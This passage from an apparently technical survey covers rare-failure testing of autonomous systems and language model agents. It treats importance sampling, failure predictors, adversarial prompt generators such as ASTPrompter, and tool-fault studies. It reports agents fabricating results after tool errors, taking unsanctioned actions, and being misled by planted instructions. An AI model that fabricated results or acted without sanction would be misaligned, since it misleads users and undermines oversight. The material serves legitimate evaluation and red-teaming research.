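
- an input where the prediction is most uncertain
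- an input on the predicted boundary between passing and failing
- a random input from the predicted failing region, chosen in proportion to its probability in operation

All three choices initially favour inputs that are likely in operation. At the end, the method calculates what share of the operating probability lies in the predicted failing region.

The researchers tested a neural network that detects the runway in camera images during landing. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. A test counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. In 999 tests, the method found 571 failures (57%), but it estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. Direct Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in the same number of tests.

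The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the best evidence of accuracy comes from artificial problems. In one of these, the failures lie in two separate squares, one less likely than the other. The table shows averages over five attempts with 90 tests each.

| How the method chose its tests | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | 4% | 4% |
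| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failing region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Choosing only uncertain inputs found the fewest failures but estimated the failure probability almost as accurately as using all three rules together. Moss and colleagues explain that a search along the boundary also needs exploration, or it concentrates on one group of failures.

The savings are smaller for the runway problem than for problems with rarer failures. At a failure probability of 0.58%, direct Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error in about 17,000 runs, which is feasible with a fast simulator. The method also depends on having few inputs, because its final calculation uses a 500 by 500 grid, and the same spacing in six dimensions would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points.

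For deterministic systems, the estimate comes from the Gaussian process rather than the detector. If the Gaussian process wrongly labels a region as safe, no weight corrects the error. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) instead uses a surrogate to shape the proposal distribution. The weighted average can then come from runs of the real simulator, so surrogate errors affect the estimate only through the proposal.

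## Failure predictors learned from weaker agents

A model that predicts failures has to learn from examples of them. If a system fails once in 100,000 runs, a tester may use up the available test runs without seeing a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed learning from failures that occur earlier in the agent's training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning fails often at that stage, and those failures may show where the finished agent is still weak.

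### Choosing where a run starts

The method deals with starting conditions, such as the shape of a road or the pose of a robot. In this section, x is a starting condition, p(x) is its probability in normal operation, and f(x) is the probability that a run from x ends in failure. f(x) is a probability because chance events during the run can also affect the outcome. A neural network, the failure predictor, estimates f(x) from x alone.

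The search for a failure works as follows:

1. Draw many starting conditions from p(x), without simulating any of them.
2. Use the network to predict the failure probability of each.
3. Run the agent from the one with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent does not fail, repeat with a new batch.

Almost all the work happens in step 2, where each candidate requires only one evaluation of the network. Every candidate comes from p(x), so the search cannot return a road or pose that would never occur in normal operation.

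### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on runs of earlier versions of the agent, which they call a continuation approach. An early version that fails in one run out of 20 will fail about 5,000 times in 100,000 runs, while the final agent may fail once. Developers also have many of these runs already, because training produces them.

The early failure rates are far too high for the final agent, but this need not matter. Suppose that the failure probability is the product of two factors,

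f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent),

where g measures how difficult the start is and h how weak the agent is. Let g be 0.8 for a road with a hairpin bend and 0.02 for a gentle one. An early agent with h = 0.5 fails on 40% of runs on the first road and 1% on the second. A final agent with h = 0.00005 fails on 0.004% and 0.0001%. A predictor trained only on the early agent overestimates both probabilities by a factor of 10,000, yet it still ranks the hairpin first, so the search runs the right road.

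Real agents improve by a larger factor from some starts than from others. The search can still work as long as the starts that were most dangerous for the early agents remain among the most dangerous for the final one.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

To estimate the overall failure probability P, the tester can use the predictor to build a proposal q(x) for importance sampling, again with weights p(x)/q(x). The best proposal is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. That means minimising the mean square of the weighted failures,

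sum over x of q(x) × f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]² = sum over x of p(x)² f(x)/q(x).

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one start to another must leave this sum unchanged. The rate at which the sum falls as q(x) grows is p(x)² f(x)/q(x)², so this quantity must be the same for every x. It follows that

q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x),

and the mean square is then the square of the average of √f(x) over normal operation.

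Sampling in proportion to p(x) × f(x) is sometimes no better than direct Monte Carlo. With q(x) = p(x) f(x)/P, each term in the sum becomes P × p(x). If every start has some chance of failure, the terms add up to P, which is also the mean square for direct Monte Carlo.

Suppose 90% of starts fail with probability 0.0001 and the other 10% with probability 0.01, so P is 0.00109. The table compares three ways of sampling the starts, assuming a perfect predictor.

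| Starts sampled in proportion to | Runs from the riskier starts | Runs that fail | Mean square | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x), direct Monte Carlo | 10% | 0.11% | 0.00109 | 92,000 |
| p(x) × √f(x) | 53% | 0.53% | 0.00036 | 30,000 |
| p(x) × f(x) | 92% | 0.92% | 0.00109 | 92,000 |

Sampling in proportion to the square root of f(x), rather than f(x) itself, cuts the variance about threefold. Sampling in proportion to f(x) produces the most failures, but only 8% of its runs begin from the safer starts, so a failure from one of them has a weight of 10.9, compared with 0.11 for a failure from a riskier start. The safer starts therefore account for 90% of the mean square, although they contribute 8% of P.

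This result is consistent with the ideal proposal in the previous section, which draws failures in proportion to their probability and has no variance. There the tester sets every disturbance, so a given sequence either fails or does not, and f(x) is always 0 or 1. Both values equal their own square roots, so the two proposals are the same. The square root matters when the outcome of a run remains uncertain after the tester has chosen the start.

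In practice, the tester has to use the network's predictions in place of f(x). Multiplying every prediction by the same constant does not change the proposal or the weights, so an error in the predictions' overall level does no harm here either. But estimation requires more than a correct ranking, because the proposal depends on the ratios between predictions.

### Results for a driver and a humanoid

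Uesato and colleagues tested two simulated agents. One drove a car, with the shape of the track as the starting condition, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid robot that started in varying standing poses, and failed if the robot fell.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to a first failure: direct Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to a first failure: predictor | 5 | 33 |
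| Reduction in episodes for finding a failure | 200-fold | 3,300-fold |
| Reduction in episodes for estimating the failure probability | 14-fold | 34-fold |

An episode is one run of the agent. These counts exclude the earlier runs that supplied the predictor's training data, which is reasonable if the developers had to do those runs anyway. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports that direct Monte Carlo can be so slow that using as much computation for evaluation as for training is sometimes not enough.

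Estimation gains less than search because a search needs only a few very dangerous starts, while an estimate must account for all failures, including those from moderately risky starts. Under the square-root formula, if all failures came from a fraction a of the starts, each with the same failure probability, a perfect predictor would reduce the number of episodes by a factor of about 1/a. A 34-fold gain therefore corresponds to failures concentrated in about 3% of starts, and a 14-fold gain to about 7%.

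The researchers also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 agents. Random testing does this poorly. If a typical agent fails once in 100,000 episodes and the best fails once in a million, about 45 of the 50 will complete 10,000 random episodes without a failure and tie for first place. Importance sampling can separate such agents with far fewer episodes because it concentrates on the starting conditions where they are likely to differ. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness does not always improve with training, so developers cannot assume that the last version is the most reliable.

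### Replaying old failures

A tester can use the training log without a neural network. *Prioritized replay*, a baseline in the DeepMind experiments, reruns the final agent from starting conditions that caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. It is easy to implement, but it can only test conditions already in the log, and it does not estimate the failure probability.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested replay on three other agents, one that parked a car, one that kept a humanoid walking and one that drove along a winding track. For parking, replay triggered 31 failures, while the two best versions of their own tool, Indago, triggered 13 and 27. On the track, replay triggered 13, compared with 11 and 42 for the two Indago versions. On the humanoid, it did worse than both.

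Replay lost most of its effectiveness when the researchers trained the agents in easier environments to make them less vulnerable to their old failures. It then triggered an average of 1 failure in parking, 1 on the humanoid and 2 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for random testing. The logs also contained only 17 failures for parking and 13 for driving after the researchers discarded the first 30% of training.

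They got around this shortage by training the predictor on near misses. They gave each training run a graded score, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, instead of a pass or fail. A search guided by this predictor found 3, 12 and 10 failures on the three tasks. This approach needs a meaningful measure of closeness to failure, which the original method does not need.

### A replication and a search that changes the starts

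Biagiola and Tonella also reimplemented DeepMind's search, which they call sampling. Indago uses a similar predictor but changes an existing start step by step to raise the prediction, rather than relying on a random batch to contain a dangerous start. The predictor's gradient shows which number to change and in which direction. One version uses hill climbing to improve a single start, and another uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate a population of starts. Both work best when they begin from failures in the training log.

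The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests.

| How the tests were chosen | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago: hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago: genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

DeepMind's method worked well for parking and moderately well for driving. On the humanoid, its average rounds to the same number as random testing's, although Biagiola and Tonella report a statistically significant difference. If an agent fails in 1% of random tests, no method can find failures more than 100 times as often, so a factor of 3,300 should not be expected here. The definition of failure was also strict for the humanoid and the driver, whose simulators are not deterministic. A start counted as a failure only if more than half of ten runs from it failed.

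The 42 driving failures, the largest number in the table, were mostly alike in how the car behaved, while hill climbing found fewer but more varied failures. A search that starts from known failures can also return them almost unchanged. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only novel failures, those from starts that do not match any failure in the training log. In one of its driving experiments, a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33.0 were exact replays.

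Some failures found by a search may be ones the agent could not have avoided. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on all the failing starts, and the agents learned to handle them, so these failures were avoidable. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making the variety of the starts a second goal of the search, alongside predicted failure probability.

### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

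The approach depends on the failures of weak agents resembling those of the final one. The earliest agents are the least informative about which starts are difficult, because they act almost at random and fail from nearly any start. When Biagiola and Tonella tuned their predictors, they got the best results by discarding data from the first 50% of training for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving. A tester therefore cannot rely on the same cutoff for every task.

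Xu and colleagues tested this more directly. They took starting conditions from the training logs of a parking agent, a humanoid and a driving agent, and ran the final agents from those conditions.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, passed with the final agent | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed with the final agent | 20 | 406 | 291 |
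| Final agent's failure rate where training failed | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Final agent's failure rate where training passed | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

The last two rows follow from the counts if the rerun starts had the same failure rate as the full log. These rows largely support the assumption. On two of the tasks, the final agent is about ten times as likely to fail from a start that caused a failure in training, and on the third it is almost 90 times as likely.

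About 30% of the final agent's failures in parking, 57% on the humanoid and 44% in driving came from starting conditions that the agent had passed during training. Replaying earlier failures would miss all of these, but a predictor may find them if their starting conditions resemble ones that did cause failures.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance. If a humanoid has an even chance of falling from a certain pose, two runs will disagree half the time even if the agent has learned nothing in between. Xu and colleagues ran each start only once, so we cannot use their counts to tell such cases from real changes in the agent.

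These tests also cover only the kinds of starts that appeared in the agents' training. In a parking task, Xu and colleagues tested predictors on target spaces missing from the training data. They measured how often a predictor ranks a failing start above a passing one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. An ordinary neural network like Indago's fell from 68% to 43%, and their own predictor fell from 82% to 63%.

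A stronger agent may also fail in ways that a weaker one cannot. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, calls the assumption plausible but gives the example of an agent that learns how to start a car. A nearby car is harmless until the agent learns this, but can then lead to a crash. A predictor trained on the earlier agents would rate starting situations with a nearby car as safe, so the search would avoid them even though they had become dangerous.

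### Limiting the damage from a bad predictor

As with any importance sampling, a wrong predictor does not bias Uesato and colleagues' estimate as long as every failing start has some chance of selection, so the predictions must never be exactly zero. But a wrong predictor can greatly increase the variance. Suppose the predictor in the worked example confuses the two groups and assigns 0.01 to the safer starts and 0.0001 to the riskier ones. Sampling with the square root of these predictions gives about 8.4 times the variance of direct Monte Carlo.

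A tester can again limit this loss by drawing some of the starts, say half, directly from p(x). The variance is then at most about twice that of direct Monte Carlo, however bad the predictor is. With a perfect predictor, this mixture reduces the variance by a factor of 2.5 in the worked example, compared with 3 for the square root alone. Likewise, in a search, if every second episode begins from a random start, a useless predictor at most roughly doubles the time to a first failure. The random episodes also check the predictor, since repeated failures from starts with low predictions would show that it misses some failures.

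### Imagining the run

A predictor that uses only starting conditions and outcomes leaves out most of the training log, which also records the agent's observations and actions at each step. Xu and colleagues use these records to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a run unfolds. Given a starting condition, the model predicts the agent's next action, the resulting observation, and the probability that the run ends there and that it ends in failure. It feeds these predictions back into itself until the predicted run ends. The score of a starting condition is the predicted probability of failure, averaged over several predicted runs.

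For one comparison, they used ten predictors to score 3,000 random starts, then simulated the 50 with the highest average scores. This method is close to DeepMind's original search. The table gives the average number of novel failures.

| Predictor | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees only the start | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| World model | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

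Random testing found 0.5 failures in parking, fewer than one in driving and at most four on the humanoid. Ranking by a simple predictor therefore clearly helped on all three tasks, including the humanoid, where Biagiola and Tonella had seen little benefit. Scoring the 3,000 starts with the world models takes about 30 seconds, roughly as long as one or two slow simulations. Training each model takes 20 minutes to an hour.

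The imagined runs drift from real ones, and on the track an imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real one would have crashed. This lowers the scores, but their order can stay the same. Xu and colleagues trained on extra copies of the failures, so they use the scores only to rank starts, not as probabilities.

To find out how much the imagined runs contributed, the researchers also predicted failures from the same model's internal description of the starting state alone. Predictions became much worse for driving and somewhat worse for parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid. They suggest the humanoid's initial pose and velocity largely determine whether it will fall, while the result of a drive depends more on what happens along the way.

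### What a starting condition leaves out

Both kinds of predictor score each start once, before the real run begins. Unlike the step-by-step adversaries in the driving tests, they do not choose disturbances during the run. They therefore help little when failures depend mainly on gusts or sensor errors during the run, because every start then has nearly the same f(x) and the square-root proposal is close to direct Monte Carlo. At the crosswalk, a predictor could identify dangerous initial positions for the pedestrian, but it could not make her speed up at a dangerous moment.

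Including every later disturbance in x would add 300 numbers for the 50-step crosswalk run, and the predictor would have to learn which few of them matter. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* avoids this by choosing each disturbance based on the current state.

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) makes the same objection to predictors of starting conditions, but keeps the idea of learning from earlier versions. It treats testing each version as a Markov decision process and reuses what an adversary learned from one version when testing the next. In four series of tests in simple grid worlds and driving scenarios, this reuse showed potential to find failures with substantially less simulation than starting from scratch for each version.

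## Applying the method to language model agents

A *language model agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. It meets most of its disturbances as text, whereas a few numbers can describe most of those that a car or an aircraft meets. Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle bookings. When a customer writes to it, the agent looks up the reservation, checks the fare rules, and changes, cancels or refunds the flight. It may serve thousands of customers correctly before it wrongly refunds a ticket, so testing it is much like searching for a rare collision.

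### A booking agent in the terms of stress testing

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent of this kind from a public benchmark. One of the agent's rules requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. If a customer with two business-class flights asks to move only the first to economy, the agent has to refuse. The table shows what each part of adaptive stress testing becomes for such an agent.

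| Part | For the booking agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance: tool errors | a timeout, or a list of flights with half the rows missing | yes |
| Disturbance: user turns | the customer's next message | with changes |
| Disturbance: document contents | a fare rule or email that the agent reads | with changes |
| Disturbance model | how often each of these occurs | for tool errors; not yet for text |
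| Simulator | a copy of the database and tools, with a simulated customer | with changes |
| Failure event | a refund or booking that the rules forbid | yes, if the database records it |
| Closeness score | how near a correct run came to a forbidden action | no general counterpart yet |
| Seeds | whatever makes a run repeatable | with changes |

Tool errors need the least adaptation because they come in a limited number of kinds, the airline's logs show how often each occurs, and a program between the agent and its tools can produce one on demand.

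A customer's message usually responds to the agent's last one, so writing all the customer's messages in advance makes a test less realistic. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation and send a fixed list of messages in each test. Alternatively, a second language model can play the customer while the adversary chooses its instructions, such as telling it to leave out a required detail. The simulated customer then becomes part of the simulator. If it always gives polite and complete answers, the test leaves out the confusion that may cause failures, just as drivers trained by self-play may not make human errors.

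Documents can contain ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated fare rule, or instructions that an attacker has planted to mislead the agent. Attackers adapt to the agent, so planted instructions have no fixed frequency, and the most likely failure they cause is not well defined. Falsification suits them better because it doesn't require a frequency.

The concept of a failure event applies well to language model agents when the database records the failure. For example, a forbidden refund violates a safety property, and one recorded run is enough to show the violation. If the failure is a false statement to the customer, a person or a program has to judge the text, which introduces other errors.

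Closeness to failure is harder to measure because the agent either issues the refund or does not, with no equivalent of a distance in metres between the two. A tester could give points for warning signs, such as skipping the identity check or telling the customer that a refund might be possible. But a search that maximizes these points may settle on conversations in which the agent discusses forbidden refunds at length and never issues one, just as a search at the crosswalk can settle on pedestrians who make the car stop close by.

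### The probability of a text disturbance

The disturbance model is the hardest part to replace. A Gaussian gives a likelihood for any acceleration of a pedestrian, and a language model appears to do the same for text. It computes a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives p(a), the probability of a whole message a.

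Longer messages have lower probabilities simply because they have more tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a 5-token message has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a 50-token message 10⁻⁵⁰. A search for the most probable message would therefore tend to send very short ones. The usual remedy is *length normalization*, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens n. *Perplexity* expresses the result as a positive number:

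perplexity = exp(−log p(a) / n).

Both messages in the example have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more predictable, token by token.

Length normalization removes the bias towards short messages, but the resulting measure, perplexity, does not rank messages by probability. Suppose a message has ten tokens with a probability of 0.05 each, so its perplexity is 20. If the adversary adds ten predictable tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the perplexity falls to 6.3, although the longer message is about 1,000 times less probable. An adversary that minimizes perplexity can therefore make an unusual request score as likely by padding it with predictable text.

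A more basic problem is that p(a) describes what the model would write, and customers write differently. They misspell names, paste in confirmation emails and switch languages halfway through. A model may give such messages a high perplexity even if the airline receives them every day, and give a low perplexity to a fluent paragraph that hardly any customer would write. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that prompts people had written to provoke a chatbot had an average log perplexity of 4.28 under the model being tested, compared with 3.07 for the model's own continuations. On average, each human-written token was therefore about 3.3 times less likely. Ordinary customers may write differently from people who set out to provoke a chatbot, so the gap for a booking agent could be larger or smaller.

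Even with a perfect model of customers' text, comparing the probabilities of individual wordings would not show which disturbance is more common, because a request can have many wordings. Suppose one request has a single standard wording with probability 10⁻⁶, and another has 10,000 wordings with probability 10⁻⁸ each. The second request is 100 times as common as the first, even though each of its wordings is one hundredth as likely.

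A tester who has past conversations could avoid much of this by estimating how often each kind of turn occurs. Suppose 0.5% of customers ask to change the cabin on only one of their flights, and the adversary raises this to 50%. If the same language model writes the message in both cases, the probability of the wording cancels out of the importance weight, and a failure in such a conversation counts as 0.01 of a failure. The estimate is correct for customers who write like that language model, and the tester can compare the model's messages with real ones. But a new service has no past conversations to count, and categories chosen in advance leave out requests that nobody thought of.

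### ASTPrompter

Hardy and colleagues, a group at Stanford that includes Kochenderfer, used the tested model's own probabilities as the disturbance model. They trained an adversary, itself a language model, to write text that leads another model to produce unsafe text. Its reward for a message and the reply that follows is

α × U(reply) + ζ × U(message and reply) + γ × log p(message) / n,

where U is a score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and p is the probability that the tested model gives to the message. The weights α, ζ and γ set the balance between the three terms.

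The second term covers exchanges whose two parts are harmless alone but unsafe together. It can also reward the adversary for unsafe text that it wrote itself, which is like counting it as the car's failure when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. The third term serves the same purpose as the log probability in the original reward. But this reward has no large bonus that ranks every failure above every safe run, so the exchange that maximises it need not be the most likely failure.

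Training uses preferences between pairs of messages:

1. Take an opening text from a collection of Reddit conversations, filtered to remove unsafe ones.
2. Have the adversary write two alternative continuations.
3. Have the tested model continue each one.
4. Compute both rewards and mark the continuation with the higher reward as preferred.
5. Repeat from each of the two resulting texts until the conversation is three turns deep.
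6. Adjust the adversary so that the preferred continuations become more likely, then collect new pairs.

Three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs for each opening. Because the pairs are always new, the adversary learns from replies to its current messages instead of to those it wrote at the start.

The main test also lasted three turns, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the tested model and the starting point for the adversary.

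| Source of the messages | Replies rated unsafe | Mean log perplexity of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to elicit toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, trained on its own successful attacks | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe replies about five times as often as the best alternative. Its messages were more predictable than AdvPrompter's and the human ones, but less predictable than those of the fine-tuned and untrained models. ASTPrompter's log perplexity was 0.6 higher than the untrained model's, which Hardy and colleagues describe as almost no change. But log perplexity is an average per token, so this difference makes a typical token 0.55 times as likely and a 20-token message about 160,000 times less likely.

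All the figures in the table come from a single training run, and a second set of results is lower. For the same pair of models, the replies' average unsafety score is 0.425 in the first set and 0.227 in the second.

The second set also pairs four adversaries with four tested models. The score depends almost entirely on the adversary. For every tested model, the score is between 0.66 and 0.76 with the adversary built on Mistral 7B, and between 0.06 and 0.07 with the one built on TinyLlama. Because the four models get nearly the same score against a given adversary, the test reveals little about their individual weaknesses. The models may have just continued whatever kind of text they received.

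That would not be surprising, because the models had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. They continued text and had no tools, database or task. The choice of p has a rationale in that setting, because a model that continues its own text could produce the adversary's message unaided. That rationale does not apply to a customer's message, which comes from outside the model. The experiment shows that preference training can balance failure against perplexity, but does not measure how likely a deployed agent is to fail.

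### Stress tests of language model planners

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying an agent that acts, because its language models drive a simulated car on a motorway. At each step, the model reads a description of the nearby vehicles and chooses to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

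The adversary uses tree search, as in the aircraft tests, but it searches over versions of a single prompt. It freezes the simulation at one moment and can take nine actions: choose a cautious or an aggressive driving instruction, remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes from the description, remove the worked examples, add noise to the measurements, or shuffle the order of the details. Each level of the tree adds one change to the prompt, so even a branch seven levels deep concerns only one decision. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out disturbances over several steps.

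If the adversary must choose one driving instruction and leave at least one kind of measurement, there are 240 possible prompts. The language model answers each one five times. The researchers tried three scores. Two measure how much the five answers disagree, and the third measures how badly the chosen manoeuvres would turn out in the simulator. The adversary's reward is the increase in the score after each change. The reward has no term for probability, so it penalises removing all speed measurements no more than shuffling a list. The researchers note that a tester could penalise unlikely sensor failures.

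The researchers searched 20 moments with each of three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B. In one scene, when the prompt had the cautious instruction, noisy measurements and no speeds or lanes, Llama's five answers included all five possible actions. The next table shows how often the answers to a prompt included at least three different actions, in searches guided by the disagreement score they call action diversity.

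| Search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all prompts | 60% | 52% | 24% |
| About 60 prompts, up to seven changes | 63% | 51% | 20% |
| About 60 prompts, up to five changes | 61% | 49% | 20% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches describe a model about as well as the full one. But 60 randomly chosen prompts should also give about the same percentages as the full set. If the tree search had concentrated on prompts that confuse the model, its percentages would be clearly higher, so these results do not show an advantage over random testing.

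Disagreement also does not imply failure, because two different manoeuvres can both be safe. In a more direct test, Qwen drove for ten episodes with prompts that the third score had rated worst. Some episodes ended in crashes, but the researchers found it difficult to cause them consistently, partly because the new scenes differed from the 20 they had searched. They also tried the method on a lunar lander and a robot moving through a crowd, and describe both tests as preliminary.

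### Search-based testing of language model applications

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) directly compares search with random testing given equal resources. The paper's tool, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, tests applications such as an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants, using one request and one response per test. It describes a request by features of its content (cuisine, price, minimum rating), its style (polite, slangy, indirect) and its errors (missing words, fillers, similar-sounding words). An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates the features of earlier tests, and a language model turns each combination into a request.

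The applications return structured data, which helps supply the missing closeness score. If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, a program can count how many of these conditions the recommendation meets and give a partial score to an Italian restaurant rated 3.5. A language model also rates the wording of the reply. A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), also tests an assistant that operates windows, lights and heating. For this assistant, the tool compares the car's final state with the requested one and checks that nothing else has changed. A tester could compare the booking agent's database with the correct result in the same way, though many forbidden bookings would differ from the correct one in a single field.

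The follow-up compares the original search with one that rewards requests for being unlike earlier failures. Each method searched for two hours, and the table gives the average number of failures over repeated runs.

| Application and model | Random | Original search | Diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to unsafe requests, GPT-4o | 77 | 216 | 96 |
| Restaurants and other venues, open-source assistant, GPT-5 | 56 | 209 | 128 |
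| Restaurants and other venues, industrial assistant, GPT-5 | 123 | 191 | 137 |
| Car controls, open-source assistant, GPT-5 | 40 | 133 | 91 |

The original search found between 1.6 and 3.7 times as many failures as random testing in these four cases. The first study reports an average gain of 2.5 over its baselines and a maximum of 4.3. The diversity search found fewer failures than the original but covered more types in all five systems. On an industrial version of the car controls with GPT-5, it found 31 failures and random testing found 32, so guidance does not always help.

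These applications also fail often. In the first study, about a quarter of STELLAR's tests failed even on the strongest model. A gain of 2.5 is useful to a developer in that setting, but weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. An evolutionary search for such rare failures would start with none to combine, so only its score could guide it.

AdaT² tests conversations of several turns and is closer to the booking agent example. A language model first converses with the agent and extracts statements of the agent's rules from its replies, for example that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. The tool then combines a statement with an instruction for changing the test, such as "omit a required detail". In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs, but the tool could try only 400. It favours statements unlike those it has already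 used, and a bandit algorithm learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests and failures.

Lin and colleagues planted eight faults in the airline agent and eight in a retail agent. AdaT² detected all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults, while an earlier tool, AgentEval, detected five and two. AgentEval's test suites had fewer than a third as many tests, so the comparison does not show which tool finds more faults for the same money. The difference in test quality is clearer, and it matters because an invalid test can report a failure when the agent has done nothing wrong. Depending on the domain, between 63% and 83% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and checked for behaviour that the agent's rules or tools explicitly define, compared with 48% to 68% for AgentEval.

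*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model agent as the tester rather than the system under test. The agent tests an image classifier and a program that detects aircraft in camera images. It chooses among 1,440 combinations of attributes such as season, cloud cover and background, and Gaussian processes record where failures seem likely. It found failures faster when they shared a pattern, such as a digit missing from the classifier's training data, than when they were scattered at random. The paper shows the gains only as curves, and several entries in its reference list look like placeholders. Since neither tested system is a language model either, the work adds little evidence about testing a booking agent.

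### Faults in tools

Tool failures are the kind of disturbance that carries over best to language model agents, and Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested them in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The 30 tasks use real files, databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, a chosen tool call fails in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, disappear on half of all retries, while others, such as a denied permission, persist however often the agent retries.

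Four language models produced 2,100 faulted runs. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of these runs ended in a correct answer and 6% to 26% in a fabricated one, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In the rest, the agent either gave no result or reported that it could not finish.

The kind of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the tool denied permission, only 15% of runs ended in a fabricated answer and 78% ended in an honest failure.

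Kaynar and colleagues used a fixed grid of tasks and faults and did no searching, so their results don't measure any gain over random testing. Their percentages are also not failure rates for normal operation, because every run in the sample was meant to contain a fault. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

### Replaying a run

For a language model agent, a seed would also have to control the model's random choices, which a tester using a commercial model over the internet usually cannot ensure. Kaynar and colleagues start each run in a fresh copy of the files and databases, and Lin and colleagues reset the agent to the same initial state, but the agent may still answer differently each time. Chakraborty and colleagues store the model's answer to each prompt and reuse it, which makes the search repeatable but limits it to the first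 answer drawn. Sorokin and colleagues repeat whole experiments and average the results. For a booking agent, a tester could save the conversation and database at any step, restore both and continue from there, provided the agent has no hidden memory. Each continuation would be a new random draw, so a conversation would have a failure probability between 0 and 1, as a starting condition does in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A single failure would show only that this probability is above 0, so the tester would need repeated runs to estimate it.

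### What a run costs

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that searching 20 moments, with 24,000 answers in total, would cost $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices. That is less than half a cent per answer, but a full run costs more because it involves many model calls, often with a second model as the customer and a third as the judge. If a run costs $2, a 95% chance of seeing a failure that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run requires 30,000 runs, or $60,000. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about a million runs, or $2 million.

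Some failures are more common. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. At that rate, 35 ordinary runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one and would cost $70 at the assumed price. Building an adversary would cost more than it saved. Running the agent a few hundred times without guidance is therefore a sensible first step, and it also provides a baseline for any later search.

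For rarer failures, tool faults offer the clearest saving. Suppose logs show that the booking agent receives incomplete data in 0.1% of runs and a denied permission in 1%, and that it fabricates answers after each fault as often as the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. Incomplete data would then cause fabricated answers in 0.04% of all runs, and denied permissions in 0.15%. Denied permissions would cause nearly four times as many because they occur ten times as often, even though the agent is less than half as likely to fabricate an answer after one.

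Measuring this combined rate of 0.19% with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 52,000 ordinary runs, or $105,000. If the tester causes the faults deliberately, about 160 runs with incomplete data and 550 with denied permissions measure both percentages to that precision, for about $1,400. This is importance sampling in its simplest form, with weights taken from the logs. It covers only fabrication caused by these two faults, and it assumes that they affect the same kinds of calls in the test as in operation. Doing the same for unusual customer messages would require a comparable count of how often customers send them.

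## Predicting which language model agent tests will fail

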